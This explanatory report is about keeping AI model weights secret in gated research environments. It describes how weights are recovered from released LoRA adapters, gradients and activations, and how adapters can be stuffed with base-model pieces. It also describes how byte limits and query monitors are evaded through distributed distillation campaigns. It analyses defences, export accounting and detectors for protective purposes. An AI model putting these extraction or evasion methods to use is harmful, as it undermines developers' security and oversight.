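The attacker has to assume a rank for the adapters. Horwitz and colleagues found that starting with the full rank was often slow and inaccurate, so they start at 1 and double the assumed rank whenever the fit stops improving. For Mistral, whose adapters had rank 64, the program jumps to 64 halfway through if it hasn't already reached it. On Stable Diffusion, an image generator, more than 95% of layers reached a squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or better with this schedule, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

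An attacker who doesn't know the ranks can find them by differencing. Subtracting two versions cancels *W* and leaves the difference between two adapters, whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. Suppose the pairwise differences between three versions have ranks 24, 40 and 48. Adding the first two ranks, subtracting the third and halving gives 8, the rank of the adapter that the first two differences share, just as three totals gave r's pay. Horwitz and colleagues solved the general problem with a linear program, which found the right ranks in all of several hundred tests.

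The same subtraction shows whether two models share a base. When the researchers put a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into a set made from 1.5, its difference from every other version had full rank.

### How well it worked

The main error measure is the base-10 logarithm of each layer's mean squared error, averaged across layers. A score of −16 therefore means that weights are typically off by about 10⁻⁸.

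| Model | Versions used | Adapter rank | One fine-tuned version | Average of the versions | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on ranked pairs of answers | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

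Averaging exponents makes the attack look more successful than it is. If 90 layers out of 100 reached 10⁻²⁰ and the other ten only reached 10⁻⁶, the score would be −18.6, although a tenth of the layers had failed. Horwitz and colleagues chose the measure so that a few bad layers wouldn't dominate it. They therefore also compared the models' behaviour. The recovered Stable Diffusion drew nearly the same pictures as the original, scoring 0.009 on a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.514 for a fine-tuned version. The recovered Mistral gave answers very close to the original's, even though its fine-tuning had included training on ranked answers, which developers use to make models safer.

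The second Mistral model had the lowest error score, yet it took eight versions to recover its behaviour, so scores can't be compared across models. The Stable Diffusion adapters are the most realistic test, because people outside the research team made them and posted them on Civitai, an online marketplace. The researchers fine-tuned the Mistral versions themselves, on overlapping samples of the same data. They knew of no family of language models that a developer had both aligned with LoRA and released in several versions.

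Recovery was harder when the adapters had higher rank. In one set of tests on five versions of the image classifier, the score worsened from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, about as bad as using a fine-tuned version in place of the base. Five rank-32 adapters have a combined rank of at most 160, well below the matrix's width of 768, so the versions probably contained enough information to recover the base and the procedure failed to find it. A better procedure might need fewer versions, as Horwitz and colleagues expected.

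They also said that fully fine-tuned models, in which training changes every weight freely, are probably the hardest case. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) explains this by treating the change from full fine-tuning as a low-rank part plus a remainder that behaves like random noise. The attack can remove the low-rank part but can only reduce the noise by averaging, and averaging 100 versions would make it just ten times smaller.

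### Defences since 2024

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and noted that a developer cannot recall a model that is already public. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues have since tested a defence in *LoREnc* (2026). They remove the four largest patterns from each base matrix before they put the model on customers' phones. They add the missing patterns to the adapters of paying users, and keep part of each adapter in protected hardware. An attacker who compares the files on many phones can still find the matrix they share, but it lacks those patterns. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, the error stayed high however many adapters the attacker collected.

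Ahn and colleagues claim only practical resistance, with no formal guarantee, and one of their own results shows the limits of that resistance. When they further trained the damaged image generator on 100,000 examples, its score for matching pictures to prompts rose from about 0.12 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original. An attacker could therefore regain roughly three-quarters of the score lost to the defence without recovering the weights.

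Another defence, ArrowCloak, tries to protect a company's private fine-tuned weights on a customer's machine by adding a low-rank mask and shuffling them. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), the mask hides little because it reuses one direction across many columns. An attacker with the public base model can find that direction, remove it, undo the shuffling and rebuild the private weights without querying the model.

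### A series of adapters is a series of gradients

An adapter contains no copy of *W*, but training computed it from *W*. Let *G* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the base matrix. The gradient with respect to *B* is *GA′*, where *A′* is *A* with its rows and columns swapped, and the gradient with respect to *A* is *B′G*. (Both also carry the factor *α*/*r*, here 1.) Training starts with *B* at zero, so on the first step *A* doesn't move, and *B* becomes

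−(step size) × *GA′*.

For the single token in the gradient example, *G* had the rows (5, 10) and (−30, −60). If *A* starts as (1, 2), then *GA′* is (25, −150), and with a step size of 0.001 the exported *B* is (−0.025, 0.15). Dividing *B* by −0.001 recovers *GA′*, which gives the reader two equations for the entries of *G*. A second adapter, trained on the same token with *A* starting as (1, 0), gives (5, −30), which is the first column of *G*. Subtracting this column from (25, −150) and halving the result gives the second column. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and adapters of rank 16, the reader would need 256 adapters to get the whole gradient.

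She may not need all of it. The column (25, −150) is a multiple of the token's error signal, (0.5, −3). Someone who exports one-step, one-token adapters for two neighbouring matrices gets the error signals on both sides of one of the matrices, which the gradient calculation for recovering weights requires. In principle, about 4,096 such adapters could supply enough error signals to recover a matrix with 4,096 outputs. No experiment has shown this, and no honest project would want thousands of adapters trained on one token each.

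Ordinary training hides most of this. Adam, the optimiser that most researchers use, scales each update by the recent size of that entry's gradient. On the first step, all the entries of *B* move by nearly the same amount, so the file shows only whether each entry went up or down. After thousands of steps on varied text, *B* is a blend of many error signals, and training has added a blend of the layer's inputs to *A*. But researchers often save the adapter at regular intervals, and subtracting one saved copy from the next isolates the change made by the steps between them. Someone who requests every saved copy is therefore requesting much more information than someone who requests only the final adapter.

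Gradients of *B* and *A* can also reveal the training text. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only gradients to a central server. An earlier attack worked only when the text had no more tokens than the adapter's rank. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) removes that limit by assuming a dishonest server that tampers with the model before sending it out, so that each column of *B* reveals a different token. In a gated environment the developer is in the server's position, so a hospital that fine-tunes on patient notes there has to trust the developer with those notes.

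### What a finished adapter shows

Researchers can also learn about the training data from a finished adapter. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) trained 36 adapters for one small language model on 18 datasets from five fields, including medicine and code. A classifier then predicted the field of adapters trained on datasets it had not seen. Its accuracy was 42% using statistics of the weights, 61% using the tuned model's activations and 64% using the model's text, compared with 20% by chance. The 42% is uncertain, because a stricter margin of error includes chance. But it probably understates what the weights contain, because the classifier was given only the sizes of the weight changes, not their directions. When the classifier had seen another adapter trained on the same dataset, it identified the dataset correctly every time.

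Other studies have also extracted information from adapters. *W2T* (2026) predicted attributes of the training data, such as facial features, from adapter weights alone. An adapter responds to only a few directions in its input, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses those directions to find what the adapter responds to.

An adapter can also reveal which base model it was trained on. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) compared adapters for seven image-and-text models with the same design. Two adapters trained for the same task on one base tend to point in a similar direction, since both runs begin with the same gradient, while adapters from different bases are almost unrelated. Comparing an adapter of unknown origin with reference adapters from each candidate reliably identified its base. An outsider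 can't learn individual weights this way, and a developer could use the method to trace unauthorised copies.

Stronger methods need the base model as well. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public text for documents whose summed gradients pointed from the base weights towards the fine-tuned ones. A news classifier trained on the documents they picked was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the original training data. But for language models trained on web pages, the chosen documents were barely more similar to the hidden training data than random documents were. The method can find data that has a similar effect without recovering the original records.

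*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the mix of topics in the training data. Its average error was 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing an equal mix. The method needed sample data from the same source as the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) improved six membership-inference attacks by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base.

The developer can calculate the gradients or comparisons that these three methods use, but an outsider with only an exported adapter can't, despite having the weight difference. The documented risk from final adapters is therefore mainly to the researcher's data. None of these experiments recovered a base model's weights from adapters alone.

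### Exporting fine-tuning results

A gated environment can therefore release a final adapter far more safely than a merged checkpoint, provided that the adapter was produced by training. A dishonest researcher could set *B* equal to *W* and *A* to the identity matrix, so that the "adapter" contained the base model's weights. A limit on rank prevents this but allows a slower version. She could fill a rank-16 adapter with the 16 largest patterns in a 4,096-wide matrix, put the next 16 in another file, and have the whole matrix after 256 files, each of normal size and format. LoREnc puts pieces of the base model into adapters this way for a legitimate purpose. The pieces matter, since removing four patterns per matrix made Llama 3 useless at predicting text.

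The developer can prevent this by running the training with its own code, so that researchers supply the data and a few settings but never write to the adapter file. It can also set a minimum number of training tokens and steps, and release only the final version of the adapter. Before publishing a merged model, it should check whether it has already released the matching adapter.

Full fine-tuning produces no adapter, and the finished model can't leave the environment. The environment could subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and use PHLoRA's method to compress the difference into a low-rank adapter. The researcher would lose some accuracy, and she would have to run the adapter inside the environment because it only works with its base model.

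## Keeping a cumulative account for jobs on model weights

A limit on an adapter's rank applies to one export at a time. Over a year, the activations, logits and adapters that several teams export could still add up to part of the model. Whoever reviews their jobs therefore needs to keep a running total, as the U.S. Census Bureau does for the estimates it releases, although deciding what to count is difficult.

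### Counting bytes

The crudest cumulative account adds up the size of all the jobs' outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, suggests limiting this total as one way to let approved researchers run any code on the weights. Its example is a yearly limit of 1% of the size of the weights.

A limit on the total bytes released holds against any attack, including one that combines releases in a way no reviewer has thought of. Files totalling 1,000 bits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so they can pick out one model from at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰. An attacker cannot get past this bound by subtracting the files, solving them together or hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking results.

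A cumulative account is weaker against a thief who already has a related model. If she has last year's version, or the public model the developer started from, she needs only the changes, which may be no larger than an adapter.

The developer must also decide what to count as the model's size. Suppose it has 100 billion weights stored in 16 bits each, or 200GB. RAND points out that 4-bit copies still perform decently, that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous, and that people will probably find more ways to shrink models. It suggests treating the effective size as at most a tenth of the size in memory. A tenth is 20GB here, so a limit of 1% a year would be 200MB for all researchers together.

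Individual quotas do not guarantee such a total. RAND's examples include a quota of 1GB a month for each approved researcher and a cap of 50 accounts, which together allow 600GB a year. For a 1TB model, the size RAND has in mind, 1% is 10GB before any discount. The developer would have to enforce the total as well as the quotas. It should choose a round figure, because a researcher who knows that her team's limit is exactly 1% can work out the size of the model.

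RAND argues that an output limit of 400KB an hour (roughly 900 bits a second) need not hinder researchers, because a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second. That is true of someone reading results on a screen, but interpretability researchers feed activations into further calculations. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work.

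### Thirty weights for every number

At American data centres, a request goes to the review board if the sample has fewer than 30 people per estimate. A laboratory could apply the same ratio to a matrix by allowing one released number for every 30 weights. The feed-forward matrix with 4,096 inputs, 16,384 outputs and 67.1 million weights would then have an allowance of about 2.2 million numbers. That covers the activations of about 546 tokens, or roughly 400 words of text, at a point where the model's width is 4,096.

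This leaves a wide margin against the attack that solves for a matrix from its inputs and outputs. One input-output pair for this matrix has 20,480 numbers, so the allowance covers 109 pairs, while the attack needs 4,096. But the allowance greatly hinders research.

| Result | Numbers | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test scores | 1,000 | under 0.1% |
| One probe or steering vector | 4,096 | 0.2% |
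| Rank-16 adapter for this matrix | 328,000 | 15% |
| Activations for 5,000 statements, one token each | 20.5 million | 9 times |
| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 537 million | 240 times |
| Activations of a million tokens | 4.1 billion | 1,800 times |

Evaluations, probes and a handful of adapters would pass. Exporting activations for 5,000 true and false statements to try out different probes would fail. Exporting activations to train sparse autoencoders would also fail, as would publishing a sparse autoencoder trained on the protected machine. As at the Bureau, exceeding the ratio could lead to further review instead of a refusal.

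The ratio would work badly if a laboratory applied it only to the whole model, because for 100 billion weights it allows 3.3 billion numbers, enough to completely solve for 39 matrices of this size. The Bureau's officers watch for the same problem in small subgroups of large samples.

The ratio also doesn't account for how much data each number can hold. A 32-bit number has room for eight 4-bit weights, so a job designed to leak weights could stay within the ratio and still export more than a quarter of the matrix. It also doesn't distinguish a file of inputs from a file of inputs and outputs, which reveals much more.

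### Counting independent pairs

A reviewer could get a more exact measure by adapting the row-space test for totals of pay. For each matrix, the reviewer records the inputs whose outputs have also left the environment and counts how many of those inputs are linearly independent. If 1,000 are independent, a reader knows what the matrix does in 1,000 of its 4,096 input directions and nothing about the rest. The calculation needs a table of at most 4,096 by 4,096 entries per matrix, far smaller than the one for auditing a database of 100,000 people.

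Suppose that in one year four teams study the same matrix in the 100-billion-weight model. They save their results in 16 bits, and all the inputs are independent.

| Release | Size | Running total | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: inputs for 2,000 tokens of a public test | 16MB | 16MB | 0 |
| Team B: outputs for the same 2,000 tokens | 66MB | 82MB | 2,000 |
| Team C: inputs and outputs for 1,500 other tokens | 61MB | 143MB | 3,500 |
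| Team D: inputs and outputs for 1,000 more tokens | 41MB | 184MB | 4,096 (all) |

Anyone with all four files can solve for the matrix. If the laboratory kept a separate account for each team, the largest would show 1,500 pairs, and the accounts for teams A and B would show none. The total size is also below the 200MB limit. Under the 30-to-1 ratio, team A's file would have gone to a second reviewer because the file is nearly four times the matrix's allowance, but that reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it.

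Recovering one matrix does not really defeat the byte limit, because one matrix is less than 0.1% of this model. Recovering every matrix this way would take more numbers than the model has weights, so the limit would stop the theft long before it was complete. Individual weights don't need protection as individual people do, so a simple total is mostly enough. Counting pairs is useful mainly for a developer who wants to keep particular layers secret or who sets a generous total.

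To count pairs correctly, the reviewer has to record the exact point in the layer, the text, the precision and the model version, because a job's title doesn't give enough detail. At a linear layer, an average over many tokens counts as much as a single token, and she has to count error signals from gradients separately. She also has to keep any file of inputs in the record indefinitely, since another team may later ask for the matching outputs.

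The record of past exports still matters after the model is updated. Suppose the first row of the small payroll layer is 20 and 30, and an update changes the 20 to 20.1. Someone exported the input (10, 20) with the output 800 before the update, and (10, 10) with 501 after it. A reader who treats both as coming from the same model gets 20.2 and 29.9, which is close to either version. The account should therefore continue through updates and fine-tuned versions, and start again only when the developer trains a new model from scratch.

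Even a correct count of pairs can understate how closely someone can imitate the matrix. Real activations hardly vary in some directions, so 2,000 pairs may be enough to imitate the matrix well on ordinary text, although they cover only 49% of its directions.

### Trying the theft

A developer can test how much a set of releases reveals by trying to rebuild the model from them. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, did this for decision trees that customers pay to query. Their monitor trains its own tree on each customer's queries and the answers she received, then measures how well that tree classifies a set of test cases. Dividing this by the same measure for the owner's tree gives an "extraction status" as a percentage. The monitor warns the owner when a customer's status passes a chosen threshold.

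A version that needs less storage keeps only the smallest and largest values of each feature that a customer has asked about in each region of the owner's tree. Suppose a region runs from 0 to 10 on each of two features. One customer's questions run from 2 to 6 on the first feature and from 1 to 5 on the second, a box that covers 16% of the region. Another customer's questions run from 5 to 9 on the first and from 4 to 9 on the second, which covers 20%. The box around both sets of questions runs from 2 to 9 and from 1 to 9 and covers 56%. With a threshold of 50%, the two customers trigger a warning only when their questions are combined.

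Testing every group of customers is impractical, since 1,000 customers form more than 8 trillion groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues instead build up a group by repeatedly adding the customer who raises the joint status most, which takes about 5,000 trials. This method can miss a group whose members reveal little until they are all together. A gated environment with a few dozen researchers can pool everyone's results instead of searching for groups.

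For a language model, the developer would combine all the exported files, solve for as many matrices as possible, put them into a copy of the model and see how well the copy predicts text. It should also train the copy for a few more minutes, because that was enough to repair the stolen copies of Pythia-70M and GPT-2. The developer has the true weights, so it can measure exactly how close the attack came, whereas output checkers have to guess what outsiders already know. But the test covers only the attacks that the developer tries, so it can supplement a limit on bytes but can't replace one.

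### Why differential privacy does not carry over

Giving each job on the weights a share of a differential privacy budget would add up the losses correctly but protect the wrong thing. Differential privacy hides one person's record while keeping the overall statistics accurate. In a model, no single weight matters, and the overall pattern is the secret.

Suppose a laboratory treats each weight as a record, so that changing one weight barely changes the probability of any result. A thief then can't learn whether a particular weight is 0.0137 or 0.0138, but she doesn't need to, because a copy in which every weight is slightly wrong still works, as 4-bit copies do. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the whole model. If changing one weight can multiply a result's probability by up to e^*ε*, changing *k* weights can multiply it by up to e^*kε*. With an *ε* of one millionth per weight, the limit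 for seven billion weights is e^7000, which is too large to give any protection.

If the laboratory instead required results to look much the same whichever model produced them, it would have to add so much noise that researchers could not learn about the particular model they were studying. Suppose the model scores 85% on a multiple-choice test and an untrained model scores 25% by guessing. To hide that 60-point difference with *ε* = 1, the laboratory would have to add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 85 points, which would make the score useless.

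Some defences use the same kind of accounting without offering the guarantee. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that keeps a running total for each user. Each query adds more to the total the more a group of models, trained on the service's own data, disagree about the answer. Before the user sees the answer, her computer has to solve a puzzle, which gets harder as her total grows. The computer must find a string of characters whose hash (a scrambled digest) begins with a given number of zero bits, and each extra zero doubles the expected work.

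Attackers' totals grew up to seven times faster than those of ordinary users. The defence increased attackers' computation up to 100-fold and ordinary users' less than twofold. But an attacker who does the work still gets exact answers, so the total measures leakage without limiting it. It also measures leakage about the training records, which Dziedzic and colleagues use as a stand-in for leakage about the model. Another proposal, *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), adds noise and allocates the privacy budget according to an estimate of how much of the model has already leaked. Both count each answer according to an estimate of what it reveals. A laboratory could do the same, but it would have to measure the leakage in bits or in recovered directions.

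### Rounding, noise and summaries

Rounding lets a researcher take more results within the same number of bytes. At 16 bits per number, 200MB holds the activations of about 24,000 tokens at a width of 4,096. If she needs to know only which numbers are positive, one bit each is enough, and the same limit covers about 390,000 tokens. She loses the sizes of the activations, which she would need to build a steering vector or train a sparse autoencoder.

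Adding noise to a linear layer's outputs delays an attacker, but the noise averages out, as it does in counts. With ten times as much noise, she needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same accuracy. She can collect them if exports are unlimited but not under a byte limit, so noise and a limit work better together than separately. Unfortunately, the limit also stops an honest researcher who has to average away the noise to find a small effect.

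Summaries reveal the least, since a thousand test scores rounded to whole percentages take up less than a kilobyte. A team can train its probes and autoencoders on the protected machine and leave with only the scores and plots, as many health researchers leave with only tables. But the team then can't browse the raw activations at home for unexpected patterns, and each new idea requires another job. Other scientists also can't check the published result against the data.

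Remote services for interpretability already keep most of the data on the server, for a different reason. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a library and a service that let researchers share very large models. The library, NNsight, turns a researcher's code into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them. The service, NDIF, runs the graph inside a model that is already loaded and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. The models' weights are public, so the service doesn't need to hide them. It saves researchers the expense of running the models themselves and reduces the movement of activations between machines.

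Such a graph would help a reviewer of jobs on a secret model, because it shows what the code will read, change and return before anything runs. A program could automatically enter each saved value in the account. But NNsight is designed to support any experiment a researcher could write for a model on her own computer, including gradients, changes to the weights and whole training runs. A service for a secret model would have to reject many of these. RAND warns that popular interpretability software does not meet RAND's rules, because it gives users full access to the weights.

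Tight restrictions would widen an existing gap between the models that interpretability researchers study and the strongest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on the MMLU test, although much better open models were available. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of running large models. Research on the strongest closed models also depends on what their developers allow.

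RAND describes one arrangement with no limit on results. Staff work freely with the weights on a computer or network with no outside connections, and may not bring electronic devices into the room or take them out. They can leave with only what they remember or write on paper. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible research but expensive and hard to expand.

RAND's stricter security levels restrict what outside evaluators can do. At the level meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers, third parties never get access to the weights or to the protected machines. All requests pass through simple hardware that supports only inference and, if necessary, fine-tuning. An outside team could still submit test questions, but it couldn't examine activations. RAND offers these levels as benchmarks for judging security, so they do not show what any laboratory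 does.

### What a weight account misses

Some secrets are far smaller than any workable limit on bytes. For example, the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5 is a single number, and OpenAI asked the team that found it not to publish it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's report on weights, concludes that the techniques and design knowledge behind a model are harder to contain than its weights because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

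Someone can also copy a model's ability to do a particular task without copying its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The student already has its own weights and many abilities, so the answers only have to supply what it lacks.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student model examples of reasoning to copy. Others had Claude grade answers against a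 list of criteria, so that its grades could train another model.

By its own account, Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests, signs in the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It also uses the episode to support export controls, which it already favoured, and does not report how much the student models improved. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

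A campaign of DeepSeek's reported size would fall well below a byte limit designed to protect weights. If each answer had 500 words, or about 3KB, 150,000 answers would total 450MB, less than half the monthly quota that RAND suggests for one researcher.

### Looking for campaigns in the questions

Providers therefore also look for suspicious patterns in customers' queries. Early detectors examined each account separately. PRADA (2019) looks for queries whose spacing differs from ordinary use. Dziedzic and colleagues note that it misses attacks that use only natural data. PRADA also assumes that one account contains the whole attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests a window of traffic that may mix many users' queries.

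Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted artificial campaigns in real chat logs, using 50 accounts per campaign. Each account sent about as many questions as an ordinary user. Detectors that judged accounts separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns. A detector that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual questions caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the 17 held-out test weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When the campaigns mixed in ordinary questions, the best version of this detector caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

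These rates are probably a poor guide to a large commercial service, because the 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each window but would be only 0.05% of 100,000 customers. Khilar found no usable detector when the campaign had 2.5% of the accounts or fewer. In tests with a small student model, however, campaigns that escaped every detector passed on at most 42% of the ability that a detectable campaign did.

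Some attackers reportedly relay the requests of real customers, which may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary traffic by the questions alone. Khilar gives a simple limit on detection. Suppose that in 10% of weeks a group of honest users behaves exactly as the campaign would, and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks. The monitor can then raise an alarm in at most one in ten of the weeks when the honest group appears, so it can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

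Honest evaluators are hard to tell apart from distillers for the same reason. When groups of 3 or 10 accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions, the detector raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. Linking accounts by other means helps much more. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign, although this test assumed that the campaign's size was known and set its thresholds with hindsight.

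The operator of a gated environment knows who its users are, so it can register evaluators in advance and pool their results without guessing which accounts belong together. It still has to decide whether evaluators may take away the model's full answers. Khilar's student models were trained on the answers to only 3,000 questions, fewer than many ordinary evaluations use. Releasing only the scores would give a student model almost nothing to learn from, but outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators' marking.
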